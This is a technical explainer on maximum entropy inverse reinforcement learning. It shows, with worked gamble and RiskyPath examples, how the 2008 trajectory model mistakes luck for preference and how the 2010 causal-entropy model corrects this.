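More generally, adding a bad outcome with probability p to an action can't lower its value by more than −log(1 − p), however bad the outcome is. For a 1% risk, that limit is about 0.01. If each mile of road is worth −1 to a driver and one of two routes has an added 1% chance of a fatal crash, the driver in the trajectory model still prefers the dangerous route when it is more than about 16 metres shorter.

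### RiskyPath

RiskyPath is Gleave and Toyer's simplified version of a problem in Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). The agent can take a two-step route that always reaches the goal, or a one-step shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and a bad state the other half. The goal has a reward of +1 and the bad state has a reward of −100. The shortcut's average return is therefore −49.5, so an agent that cares about the average should practically never take it.

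Suppose rewards are not discounted and the agent collects the reward of its final state once. The sure route has weight e¹, or 2.72. The successful shortcut has half that weight, and the failed one has a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁴. The trajectory model therefore gives the shortcut a probability of one third. If the backup used the ordinary average, the probability would be about 10⁻²².

The model gives the shortcut a probability of one in three, which is far too high, but it still favours the sure route. Both routes offer the same prize, and the shortcut's log probability is 0.69 lower. The model would favour the shortcut only if the agent had a reason to hurry, such as a discount factor γ below 1, which reduces the value of later rewards. Gleave and Toyer say that the model favours the shortcut when γ is "sufficiently small", and the threshold depends on how the discounting works.

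Suppose a reward counts in full on the first step and γ times as much on the second. The shortcut is then worth 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, and the sure route is worth γ. The model assigns the shortcut a higher probability than the sure route when γ is below about 0.31.

If the agent collects a state's reward on leaving it, as in Algorithm 1, and discounting starts from the first step, the goal is worth γ by the shortcut and γ² by the sure route. The difference is at most 0.25, less than the penalty of 0.69, so no discount factor makes the shortcut preferable. The shortcut could be preferable only if the goal's undiscounted reward were more than 2.77.

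Levine handles discounting by changing the dynamics so that each action ends the task with probability 1 − γ, with no further reward. The trajectory model distorts these probabilities too. The weights become 1 + 0.36γ for the shortcut and 1 + 1.72γ² for the sure route, and the threshold falls to about 0.21.

These thresholds are far below the usual discount factors, which tend to be close to 1. But the penalty stays at 0.69 as the rewards grow, so the threshold rises. With an undiscounted first step, it rises from 0.31 to 0.93 if the goal is worth 10 and the failure −1,000, and to 0.993 if the goal is worth 100 and the failure −10,000.

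A reason to hurry can also come from the task itself. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, a collection of small test problems for algorithms that learn from people, give RiskyPath a fixed length of five steps and let the goal pay 1 again for every step the agent spends there. Arriving a step earlier then brings an extra reward without any discounting. (Their appendix lists the wrong state as the shortcut's bad outcome, but the main text has the right one.)

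In this version, Equation 4 with the true rewards takes the shortcut about 69% of the time. Part of the increase arises because the agent has two actions at the goal, both of which keep it there. The model counts them as separate trajectories, which makes each step at the goal worth an extra log 2. For an agent that arrives one step early, that bonus exactly cancels the penalty for the coin flip, leaving the extra reward of 1 as a net advantage. The failed shortcut now loses 100 in reward on every remaining step, but this has no visible effect on the prediction.

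## What happens to the reward that is learned?

Given the true reward, the trajectory model predicts too much gambling. When IRL uses this model to infer the reward from behaviour, the learned reward is often no more favourable to risk than the true one. Because the model overpredicts gambling, fitting it to a cautious demonstrator who gambles little can lower the learned value of a win. But the model also treats outcomes as partly chosen, so fitting it to the demonstrator's losses can raise the learned value of a loss. The error depends on which values are unknown, and on whether the program maximises the likelihood of Equation 4 or follows Algorithm 1.

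The gamble example is small enough to solve every case. (The estimates below are our own calculations.) Suppose the demonstrator follows the causal model, which uses the ordinary average and so values the gamble at −1:

P(gamble) = e⁻¹ / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.269

The coin is fair, so the demonstrator plays safe 73.1% of the time, wins 13.45% of the time and loses 13.45% of the time. Assume enough demonstrations for these frequencies to be exact. The observer knows that the coin is fair and that playing safe is worth 0, and wants to infer the value w of winning and the value l of losing. The true values are w = +2 and l = −4.

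### Exact likelihood

Under Equation 4, the three trajectories have these probabilities:

safe: 1/Z, win: 0.5eʷ/Z, lose: 0.5eˡ/Z, where Z = 1 + 0.5eʷ + 0.5eˡ.

The likelihood is highest when the probability of each outcome with an unknown value equals its observed frequency. If w and l are both unknown, dividing the frequency of winning by the frequency of playing safe gives

0.5eʷ = 0.1345/0.731 = 0.184, so w = log 0.368 = −1.

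The same calculation gives l = −1, so the learned reward implies that the demonstrator doesn't care whether the coin lands on a win or a loss. Under Equation 4, a demonstrator who preferred winning would win more than half of its gambles, so equal frequencies imply indifference. The two learned rewards are also equal at other odds. If the gamble wins with probability q, then q appears in both the model's probability and the observed frequency and cancels, so each outcome gets the value log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of gambling. For this demonstrator, that value is the gamble's true average reward.

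This error can't be detected from the data, because with both values at −1, Equation 4 reproduces all three frequencies exactly. It also gives the right action probabilities, since the errors in the reward and the model cancel as long as the odds stay the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that someone who uses IRL only to imitate a demonstrator doesn't necessarily need the true preferences, but someone who wants to understand the demonstrator does. The reward learned here would be good enough for imitation but would mislead anyone using it to understand the demonstrator.

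Sometimes one of the values is already known. For example, the prize might be money, and the demonstrator's other choices might have fixed the value of money. If the observer knows that l = −4, the remaining equation is

0.5eʷ / (1 + 0.5eʷ + 0.5e⁻⁴) = 0.1345, which gives w = −1.16.

A win is now worth less than playing safe. If the observer instead knows that w = 2, the equation is

0.5eˡ / (1 + 0.5e² + 0.5eˡ) = 0.1345, which gives l = +0.38.

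This optimistic error makes the learned reward for losing higher than the reward for playing safe. With the true reward values, Equation 4 predicts a loss only 0.2% of the time. The demonstrator loses far more often, so the fit raises the value of losing until the model predicts a loss 13.45% of the time, as if the demonstrator chose to lose.

This last fit matches the frequency of losses but predicts that the demonstrator gambles 82% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. Comparing predicted and observed actions would therefore reveal this error, but not the error when both values are −1.

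### Algorithm 1

Because Algorithm 1 uses the real coin in its forward pass, it always predicts as many wins as losses. It matches the demonstrator when it predicts the right amount of gambling, which requires

0.5eʷ + 0.5eˡ = e⁻¹ = 0.368.

If l = −4, this gives w = −0.33, which is closer to the true value than −1.16 but still makes a win worse than playing safe.

If w = 2, there is no solution. The win alone contributes 3.69 to the left-hand side, about ten times too much, and the term containing l can't be negative. Algorithm 1 therefore always predicts too many losses and keeps lowering l. With a step size of 1, each update eventually lowers l by about 0.26, so l falls without limit. The final estimate depends on when the program stops, or on any penalty it applies to large weights. The other method learns a small positive reward for losing from the same demonstrations.

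When both values are unknown, a curve of solutions satisfies the equation. The updates to w and l are always equal here, so the difference between w and l never changes, and the starting point determines which solution Algorithm 1 reaches. Starting from zero, it reaches −1 for both. Starting from the true values of +2 and −4, it ends at −0.31 and −6.31. No solution on the curve gives a win a value above −0.307.

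| Unknown values | Exact likelihood | Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Win and loss | −1 and −1 | Depends on the start; −1 and −1 from zero |
| Win only (truth +2) | −1.16 | −0.33 |
| Loss only (truth −4) | +0.38 | Falls without limit |

In an extreme case from the appendix by Snoswell and colleagues, the starting state is drawn uniformly at random and every action leads to every state with equal probability. A real agent in this environment has no influence over where it goes, so its expected visits are equal across states. Algorithm 1 predicts these equal visits whatever the reward, while Equation 4 predicts more visits to states with higher rewards. Under Algorithm 1, any reward therefore fits the visits, which is appropriate because they contain no information about what the agent wants. An exact fit of Equation 4 would instead give every state the same reward, as if the agent valued them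 all equally.

### Using the learned reward at new odds

People often infer a reward to use it under different conditions. Rawat and Rust describe economic research on Denmark, which has long had a very high tax on new cars. The researchers inferred car owners' preferences under that tax and used them to predict what would happen at other tax rates. This works only if the inferred preferences still hold when the tax changes.

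Suppose we give the learned values to an ordinary planner, which maximises expected reward at the true odds. It must choose whether to accept the original gamble, and whether to accept a new one with the same outcomes but a 90% chance of winning. With the true values, the new gamble is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, so a good planner accepts it but still refuses the original.

| Values given to the planner (win, loss) | Value at 50% | Value at 90% | Decisions |
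|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −4 (true) | −1.00 | +1.40 | Refuse, accept |
| −1, −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | Refuse, refuse |
| −1.16, −4 | −2.58 | −1.44 | Refuse, refuse |
| +2, +0.38 | +1.19 | +1.84 | Accept, accept |
| −0.33, −4 (Algorithm 1) | −2.17 | −0.70 | Refuse, refuse |

With each learned reward, the planner gets one of the two decisions wrong. When losing is valued at +0.38, it accepts a gamble whose true value is −1, and it would even choose a certain loss over playing safe. When winning and losing are both valued at −1, it turns down the 90% gamble and would also turn down a certain win. If Algorithm 1 has pushed the value of losing below −18, the planner still refuses the 90% gamble, but now because the 10% chance of losing outweighs the 90% chance of winning.

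Planning with Equation 4 instead of the ordinary average doesn't fix this. Because both values are −1, changing the odds doesn't change the value of the gamble, so Equation 4 still predicts gambling 26.9% of the time when the chance of winning is 90%. The causal demonstrator would take that gamble 80% of the time.

### What one gamble can reveal

It would be unfair to blame all of this on the trajectory model. Under the causal model, a gamble that wins with probability q satisfies

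log(p/(1 − p)) = q·w + (1 − q)·l

where p is again the probability of gambling. With a fair coin, the demonstrations therefore reveal only that w and l average −1. The pairs (+2, −4), (−1, −1) and (+10, −12) all fit equally well. A causal fit that starts from zero also ends at −1 for both and also refuses the 90% gamble.

Skalse and Abate prove the general result that two rewards produce the same behaviour under the causal model exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by a redistribution of reward among an action's possible next states that keeps the action's expected reward the same, or by both. Potential shaping generalises the h(s') − h(s) additions from the deterministic case to discounted rewards. Neither change affects how a reward ranks policies in the original environment, so the ambiguity is harmless there, but it can matter a great deal if the transition probabilities change.

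One example is a slippery grid that wraps around at the edges. An agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. Suppose a straight step right is worth +9 and each diagonal step right is worth −3, with the signs reversed for steps left. Trying to go right is then worth 1 on average. It is also worth 1 on average if the straight step is worth −9 and each diagonal step +6, again with the signs reversed for steps left. Nobody can tell these two rewards apart by watching the agent on the slippery grid. If the grid stops being slippery, only straight steps remain, so the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

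Even a small change in the odds can make a reward that fit the original behaviour misjudge a gamble. With a fair coin, a win worth 1,002 and a loss worth −1,004 average −1, the same as the true values. If the chance of winning rises to 51%, the gamble averages +19.06 with these values but −0.94 with the true ones. Skalse and Abate prove that any difference in the dynamics, even a slight one in a single state, allows the largest possible disagreement between rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well. They measure disagreement from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rewards are opposites.

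The trajectory model's exact fit with a fair coin has only one solution, but this doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate also prove that a wrong model of behaviour can't guarantee a distinction between rewards that produce the same true behaviour. The causal demonstrator behaves the same way whether the outcomes are worth (+2, −4) or (−1, −1), so Equation 4 gives the second pair because of the coin's frequencies, not because of anything the demonstrator chose.

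To separate w from l, the observer has to see choices at different odds. Suppose the demonstrator faces the 90% gamble as often as the original one. The causal model now gives two equations:

0.5w + 0.5l = −1
0.9w + 0.1l = 1.4

The only solution is w = 2 and l = −4, the true values.

Equation 4 still gives the wrong reward when the extra data are included. Fitting the new gamble alone would give both outcomes a value of +1.4, which contradicts the −1 from the original gamble. If we fit both gambles together, each with its own Z, the exact likelihood is highest at w = 0.29 and l = −0.30. The signs are now right, but a loss appears only about as bad as a win is good, when it is really twice as bad. A planner with these values would accept any gamble with more than a 50.5% chance of winning, although the true break-even point is 66.7%. At 60%, it would accept a gamble whose true value is −0.4.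 Algorithm 1 has no solution for the two gambles either. When both values start at zero, the value of winning settles at about 0.78 and the value of losing falls without limit.

The trajectory model's main fault here is that it learns the wrong reward from gambles with varied odds, even with unlimited data, whereas the causal model learns the right one. Neither model can determine the reward from a single gamble.

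### How much does a wrong model of behaviour matter in general?

No model of behaviour is exactly right, and the gamble is one example of the problems this causes. Skalse and Abate find that an observer who assumes the causal model is guaranteed to learn a reward that ranks all policies correctly only if the demonstrator also follows the causal model, although the observer can be wrong about how strongly the demonstrator favours randomness. The guarantee doesn't cover a demonstrator who follows the trajectory model, because that demonstrator can prefer the gamble when every causal agent prefers to play safe. Skalse and Abate also show that when two models can produce the same set of policies, this kind of guarantee holds in both directions or in neither. The causal and trajectory models meet this condition, since both can produce any policy that gives every action some chance. An observer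 who assumes the trajectory model therefore also has no guarantee when the demonstrator is causal, as the gamble already showed.

They also study observers who have the right kind of model but the wrong transition probabilities. Even a slight mistake in these probabilities can lead to an error of about 0.5 on their scale, where the learned and true rewards are nearly unrelated. This is relevant because the trajectory model describes an agent in tilted dynamics. The comparison is only approximate, since the theorem concerns two fixed sets of probabilities and the tilt changes with the reward. The theorem also shows only that some rewards lead to large errors, not that a typical reward would.

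Equation 4 also gets the demonstrator's options wrong, since it treats winning and losing as separate choices. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies mistakes about the available options, and Skalse and Abate cite it as evidence that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses simulated people to study the opposite situation, in which the demonstrator is optimistic and the observer assumes otherwise. It models an optimist as someone whose expectations are tilted like the trajectory model's, with a constant that sets the strength of the tilt. When the constant is 1, the tilt is the same, but the optimist subtracts no penalty for it and would therefore value the gamble at 1.99 instead of 1.31. Across the simulated biases, treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping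 one's initial beliefs about the reward. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still worked better than assuming noise. With the correct model, optimistic behaviour was more informative than perfectly rational behaviour in these tests, so the damage comes from the mismatch and not from the bias itself.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They do begin with a negative result. In any problem with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the behaviour model can produce a very large error in the reward. However, their proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a further condition, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

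(2/c) · (average KL divergence between the true and assumed action probabilities)

If the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, a better model of behaviour guarantees a smaller bound on the reward error. Small modelling errors also didn't cause large reward errors in the paper's experiments, which used grid worlds and a lunar landing game and included data from real people.

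Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error by the distance between parameters. The pairs (+2, −4) and (−1, −1) are a squared distance of 18 apart but lead to the same choice in every decision about the fair gamble. Two tiny rewards can be very close together and still lead to opposite actions. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which the causal model doesn't have when there is only one gamble.

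Even if we accept their measure, the positive result does little to support the trajectory model. At the true reward, the KL divergence between the demonstrator's 27% chance of gambling and the model's 79% is 0.61, which isn't a small modelling error. The curvature condition also fails. As the value of losing falls, the model's probability of gambling levels off at 78.7%, and its logarithm curves upwards instead of downwards whenever losing is worth less than about 2.1. The true value is −4, so the bound doesn't apply.

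## How does modelling only the actions remove the error?

Fitting either the trajectory model or the causal model (maximum causal entropy IRL) means finding the distribution over trajectories that is closest to the environment's own dynamics while matching the demonstrator's feature counts. The trajectory model allows any distribution, including one in which a fair coin lands on the winning side 99.75% of the time, while the causal model allows only distributions that an agent could produce by choosing its actions. This restriction replaces log E[exp V] with the ordinary average E[V], which lowers the probability of gambling in the running example from 0.79 to 0.27.

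### One objective, two sets of distributions

As before, let p₀ weight each trajectory by its transition probabilities alone, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The problem is to minimise KL(p‖p₀) while matching the feature counts f̃. Snoswell and colleagues prove that Equation 4 is the solution if p can be any distribution over feasible trajectories. The proof follows the deterministic derivation, with KL(p‖p₀) in place of minus the entropy. Setting the derivative with respect to a single p(τ) to zero gives

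log p(τ) − log p₀(τ) + 1 − θ·f(τ) − λ = 0, so p(τ) is proportional to p₀(τ) · exp(R(τ)).

The calculation in Equation 4 lets every p(τ) vary separately, so it can move probability from "gamble and lose" to "gamble and win" without changing how often the agent gambles, which no real agent can do.

Now suppose that p has to come from a policy acting under the true dynamics, so that p(τ) = ∏ π(a|s) · P(s'|s,a). The transition probabilities in p and p₀ cancel, leaving

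KL(p‖p₀) = E[Σ log π(a|s)] + a constant

The expectation on the right is minus the causal entropy, which is the expected sum of the uncertainties of the agent's choices. Staying close to the dynamics now means making those choices as random as possible given the feature counts.

To find the best policy for given reward weights θ, we maximise the expected return plus the causal entropy, working backwards from the end. Suppose we already know the best achievable value V(s') of every next state. Taking action a in state s is then worth

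Q(s,a) = r + E[V(s')]

The average uses the true transition probabilities because no policy can change them. It remains to choose the action probabilities in s that maximise Σ π(a|s) · (Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)). Let V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a) and π*(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Substituting Q = V + log π* turns the sum into

V(s) − KL(π‖π*)

This reaches its maximum, V(s), when π = π*. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start. The causal model therefore keeps the soft value over actions and takes an ordinary average over outcomes.

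The algebra is the same as in the earlier derivation of the tilted dynamics. The trajectory model applies it twice, to the agent's actions and to the environment's outcomes, whereas the causal model applies it only to the actions. We can also move gradually from one model to the other. Suppose the agent can replace the true outcome probabilities P with W but pays β · KL(W‖P) for it. The backup becomes

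Q(s,a) = r + β · log E[exp(V(s')/β)]

At β = 1 this is the trajectory model, and the agent gambles with probability 0.79. The probability falls to 0.36 at β = 10 and 0.28 at β = 100. As β grows without limit, the change to the odds shrinks to zero, and the probability approaches the causal model's 0.27.

### From the 2009 formula to the 2010 principle

Ziebart and colleagues first published a replacement for Equation 4 in March 2009, in the symposium paper on human behaviour modelling. The recursion printed there is missing a logarithm. If nothing is added after the final reward, it gives the gamble a probability of 0.94, which is further from 0.27 than Equation 4's 0.79.

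The paper on maximum causal entropy followed in June 2010. Its first theorem has the logarithm in the right place:

log Z(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) · log Z(s'), summed over next states.

With Q = log Z(s,a) and V = log Z(s), this is the causal backup. Both algorithms weight the next states' Z values by the transition probabilities, but the 2008 algorithm takes their arithmetic mean and the 2010 algorithm takes their geometric mean. For the gamble, these means are the 3.70 and 0.37 found earlier. Correcting the backward pass in a program that implements the 2008 method can take a single line of code.

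The 2010 paper derives this formula from an explicit rule about what the agent knows when it acts. Ziebart and colleagues take the idea of causally conditioned probability from the theory of communication channels with feedback. The probability of a sequence of actions A causally conditioned on a sequence of states S is

P(A‖S) = ∏ P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Each action depends only on the states and actions up to that point, but ordinary conditional probability, P(A|S), lets it depend on all the states, including later ones. In the gamble, a later state of "win" or "lose" shows that the agent gambled. The conditional entropy of the action given all the states is therefore zero, even though the choice was uncertain when the agent made it. The causal entropy, −E[log P(A‖S)], is 0.58 for an agent that gambles 27% of the time.

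Any joint distribution of states and actions is the product of P(A‖S), which describes the agent, and P(S‖A), which describes the environment. The causal model treats P(S‖A) as known and fixed, and estimates only P(A‖S). *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) presents maximum causal entropy as a general way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one, and also applies it to computing equilibrium strategies in sequential games.

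The principle also keeps the game-theoretic justification for maximum entropy. Suppose an adversary can pick any behaviour for the demonstrator that matches the feature counts in the known environment, and the observer has to predict each action without seeing later states. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the causal distribution minimises the largest expected logarithmic loss the adversary can cause. They add that this guarantee doesn't hold for models that maximise joint or conditional entropy and then sum over future states.

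*Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same agent in another way. The agent maximises its ordinary expected reward, but its policy must stay within a certain expected KL divergence from choosing actions uniformly at random. The demonstrator in the gamble has a divergence of 0.11 from a 50–50 choice, and no policy within that limit has a better average return than its −0.27. The paper criticises the causal model for using a single limit on the total divergence, since a real demonstrator might be careful in some states and careless in others. It proposes weighting states differently.

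### What counts as evidence

The probability of a demonstrated trajectory under the causal model has the logarithm

log p(τ) = Σ log π(a|s) + Σ log P(s'|s,a)

Only the first sum depends on the reward weights, so the second drops out when we look for the weights with the highest likelihood. Gleave and Toyer make this explicit by collecting all the transition terms into one function that doesn't contain θ. The dynamics still affect the answer through Q, because an agent's choice depends on what it expects to happen.

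The transition terms in the numerator of Equation 4 are also constants. The difference is in what each model normalises. Equation 4 has one Z for all combinations of actions and outcomes, so every outcome competes with every other for probability, and a win counts as evidence that the demonstrator likes winning. The causal model normalises over the actions available in a state. If winning is worth w and losing is worth l, a decision to gamble has log-probability

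(w + l)/2 − log(1 + exp((w + l)/2))

whether the coin then lands on a win or a loss. The observer learns from the decision to gamble and from nothing the coin does afterwards. (In practice, programs often match average feature counts instead, which gives the same answer only if the demonstrated outcomes occur at their true rates.)

This also fixes the mismatch in the 2008 algorithm, whose forward pass used the true dynamics although its policy came from Equation 4. The 2010 algorithm's forward pass uses the true dynamics too, but now the model's outcomes also follow them. The forward pass therefore computes the model's visit frequencies, so the difference between observed and expected feature counts is a true gradient. For the gamble, a change in w affects the update to l exactly as much as a change in l affects the update to w, which wasn't the case in the 2008 algorithm.

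The function being minimised is also convex in θ, because the Lagrangian is linear in θ for any fixed policy and the maximum of a set of linear functions is convex. Gradient methods with suitable step sizes therefore converge to the minimum when one exists. Ziebart and colleagues rely on two conditions to prove that the minimum solves the original problem. Some policy must achieve the feature counts, and every action must have non-zero probability. The first condition can fail when a few lucky demonstrations contain more wins than the true odds allow.

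Ziebart and colleagues call the original problem, before the Lagrangian, convex, and Gleave and Toyer say that in general it isn't, because they use different variables. The expected feature counts contain products of action probabilities from different steps, such as the chance of turning left now times the chance of turning right later. Constraints on such products are not convex in the separate probabilities, but they are linear if we treat each product P(A‖S) as a single variable.

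Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games*, get a convex problem in another way, by using the discounted frequency of each state and action as the variable. They study very large populations of interacting agents in tasks that never end. They explain that they can't use trajectory probabilities because the distribution over infinitely long paths is ill-defined. The causal model still works because it needs only a policy for each state.

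### Entropy from the agent and entropy from the environment

The original maximum entropy derivation used the entropy of whole trajectories. With random outcomes, Gleave and Toyer split this total into two parts:

total entropy = causal entropy + transition entropy

The transition entropy is the expected sum of the uncertainties of each next state given the current state and action. The trajectory entropy is the average of −log p(τ), where p(τ) = ∏ π(a|s) · P(s'|s,a). The logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which the policy terms give the causal entropy and the transition terms give the transition entropy. For the demonstrator who gambles 27% of the time, the causal entropy is 0.58 and the transition entropy is 0.27 × log 2, or 0.19, so the trajectory entropy is 0.77.

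Suppose we keep the true dynamics but maximise the total entropy instead of the causal entropy. The backward argument goes through as before, except that each action also earns the entropy of its own outcome:

Q(s,a) = r + E[V(s')] + entropy of P(·|s,a)

The trajectory-level model gives the agent a bonus for choosing actions with random outcomes. For example, a driver might choose between two equally good car parks, one that always leads to the same space and one that assigns one of 100 identical spaces at random. The random car park gets a bonus of log 100, or 4.6, so the modelled driver chooses it 99% of the time. The causal model, which models only the actions, gives no such bonus, so the driver is indifferent between the two.

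The driver is also indifferent under Equation 4, because all the spaces have the same value. But Equation 4 predicts that an agent offered the one-in-a-million lottery ticket from earlier will almost certainly win the jackpot. Maximising total entropy under the true dynamics instead leaves the agent almost indifferent to buying the ticket, because the outcome is almost certain and its entropy is only about 0.000015.

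*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* conflates these two errors when it describes the causal correction as removing "bonus entropy" that would attract an agent to noisy parts of the environment. The causal model avoids both errors, but Equation 4 never included that bonus.

Like Equation 4, the causal model still gives states a higher soft value for having more actions. Adding a second button that does the same thing as the first raises a state's soft value by log 2. The correction removes the environment's randomness from the objective, but the result still depends on how the modeller lists the agent's options.

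### The gamble under five rules

The choice of entropy and the choice of allowed distributions give four models, and Equation 3 is a fifth. The table shows the results of applying each model to the gamble with the true rewards. The last column shows the probability of gambling if a loss is worth −100 instead of −4.

| Rule | What it maximises | Distributions allowed | Probability of gambling | Share of gambles won | Probability if a loss is −100 |
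|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(return) alone | Total entropy | Any | 0.88 | 99.75% | 0.88 |
| Equation 4 | Closeness to the dynamics | Any | 0.79 | 99.75% | 0.79 |
| Equation 3 | Total entropy within each draw | Any within each draw | 0.45 | 98% | 0.44 |
| Total entropy under true dynamics | Total entropy | Only those a policy can produce | 0.42 | 50% | About 10⁻²¹ |
| Causal model | Closeness to the dynamics | Only those a policy can produce | 0.27 | 50% | About 10⁻²² |

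The top row shows the deterministic formula applied to all feasible trajectories, ignoring randomness. Multiplying by the transition probabilities, as Equation 4 does, lowers the probability of gambling only from 0.88 to 0.79. Restricting the search to distributions that a policy can produce lowers it to 0.27. Most of the error in this example therefore comes from allowing distributions that no policy can produce.

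Equation 3 and the total entropy rule give similar probabilities, 0.45 and 0.42, but for unrelated reasons. Under Equation 3, the agent knows how the coin will land, so a larger penalty hardly changes its behaviour. Under the total entropy rule, the agent loses half its gambles and receives a bonus of 0.69 for the coin's randomness. That bonus is too small to offset an average loss of 49, so the agent stops gambling when the penalty is large.

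The causal model also responds sensibly to smaller changes in the penalty. Each extra unit of penalty lowers the gamble's value by half a unit, because the coin lands on a loss half the time. If a loss is worth −6 instead of −4, the probability of gambling falls from 0.27 to 0.12 under the causal model, but by less than 0.001 under Equation 4.

### RiskyPath and continuous control

In RiskyPath, the causal model values each route at its average return, which is 1 for the sure route and −49.5 for the shortcut. The shortcut's probability therefore falls from one third under Equation 4 to about 10⁻²².

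A reason to hurry no longer changes this. Even if rewards on the second step count for nothing, the sure route is worth 0, while the shortcut, whose outcome counts in full on the first step, is still worth −49.5. In the five-step version from *DERAIL*, the causal backup counts half of the failed shortcut's repeated losses, and that half far outweighs the benefit of reaching the goal a step earlier.

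The same correction matters for tasks with continuous movement. Suppose an agent steers towards position 0 in gusty wind. Its next position x is normally distributed around the point m it aims for, with variance σ², and the value of being at x is −½cx². The ordinary average is

E[V] = −½cm² − ½cσ²

The wind adds a constant cost that the agent can't avoid, and the penalty for aiming badly is the same as in still air. Ziebart and colleagues solve the general version of this problem, with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, and the amount of noise doesn't appear in the matrices that determine the policy. The backup from Equation 4 gives

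log E[exp V] = −½cm²/(1 + cσ²) − ½ log(1 + cσ²)

Here the noise weakens the penalty for aiming badly. With c = 1 and a variance of 4, the penalty for aiming 3 units off target falls from 4.5 to 0.9. The modelled agent steers less carefully in strong wind because it assumes a lucky gust will correct its aim.

### When nothing is random

If each action has only one possible next state, the two models are the same. Their backups are then equal, as noted earlier, and both start from V = 0 at the end, so working backwards gives the same value for every state and the same probability for every action.

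The 2008 and 2010 models also solve the same optimisation problem when the start is fixed and outcomes are certain. Restricting the search to trajectory distributions that a policy can produce then excludes nothing, and the transition entropy is zero, so the total entropy equals the causal entropy. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also states that the two models are identical when every transition probability is 0 or 1.

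Gleave and Toyer's proof also assumes a fixed starting state. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent starts in a state worth 2 or one worth −4, and nothing else happens. With a single Z for both starts, the trajectory model assigns the good state a probability of 99.75%. Using a separate Z for each start removes the error. The taxi study avoided the error this way by predicting each driver's path given the trip's origin and destination.

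The equivalence also requires that later rewards are not discounted. The discounted causal model discounts later entropy along with later rewards, whereas the trajectory formula with a discounted return still counts all entropy equally. In the example with the three scenic routes, suppose all the rewards arrive on the second step and count at half their value. The trajectory formula then gives the first route a probability of 0.19, but the causal model gives it 0.24. Gleave and Toyer make their formulas agree by raising the probability of each later action to a power below 1, but the resulting numbers no longer sum to 1 over all trajectories.

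## Does the corrected method still mistake luck for preference?

The corrected method can still mistake luck for preference when there are few demonstrations. The causal model predicts that random outcomes occur with their true probabilities. But fitting it usually means matching the demonstrator's feature counts, which depend on the states the demonstrator happened to reach. After a lucky run, the fit adjusts the reward to account for outcomes the demonstrator didn't control.

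### Eighteen wins from 27 gambles

Suppose an observer records 100 demonstrations of the gamble (the example and its numbers are our own). The demonstrator plays safe 73 times and gambles 27 times, almost exactly as the causal model predicts from the true reward. Of the 27 gambles, 18 win and 9 lose. A fair coin splits 27 tosses at least this unevenly about one time in eight, so the uneven split is ordinary luck.

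Suppose winning and losing each have a feature, with unknown values w and l. The observed counts are 0.18 wins and 0.09 losses per demonstration. With a fair coin, a policy that gambles with probability p wins with probability p/2 and loses with the same probability. No policy can match both counts, because the observed wins are twice the observed losses.

A program that fits the causal model won't necessarily report a problem. It maximises the dual objective, which is the average return of the demonstrations minus the soft value of the start:

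0.18w + 0.09l − log(1 + exp((w + l)/2))

Write m for the average of w and l, and d for half their difference, so that w = m + d and l = m − d. The objective becomes

0.27m − log(1 + eᵐ) + 0.09d

The terms in m peak at m = −0.99, close to the true average of −1. The term 0.09d has no peak, so the objective grows without limit as the win's value rises and the loss's value falls. With a step size of 1, each update eventually adds 0.045 to w and subtracts 0.045 from l. Starting from zero, w and l reach about 3.5 and −5.5 after 100 updates, and 44 and −46 after 1,000.

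The predicted probability of gambling falls from 50% to 27% within the first few dozen updates and then stays there, so comparing predicted and observed actions wouldn't reveal the error. The error matters when the odds change, because after about 1,100 updates an ordinary planner using the learned values would accept a gamble with a 51% chance of winning, although that gamble's true value is −0.94. If the demonstrator had won 9 times and lost 18, the learned value of losing would rise without limit instead. Some drift is unavoidable here, because 27 gambles can't split evenly between wins and losses.

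### When the learner changes its actions to match the luck

Using fewer features can make the counts achievable, but luck still affects them. Suppose the reward is θ times the money won, where a win pays 2, a loss costs 4 and the true θ is 1. The demonstrator's 27 gambles earned 18 × 2 − 9 × 4 = 0. A policy that gambles with probability p earns −p on average, so only a policy that never gambles matches the observed earnings. Feature matching therefore raises θ without limit, even though the demonstrator gambled 27 times.

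| Wins in 27 gambles | Average earnings per demonstration | Matched probability of gambling | θ from feature matching | θ from the actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0 | Rises without limit | 0.99 |
| 14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| 13 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 9 | −0.54 | 0.54 | −0.16 | 0.99 |

The demonstrator makes the same choices in every row. In the last row, bad luck alone gives money a negative weight.

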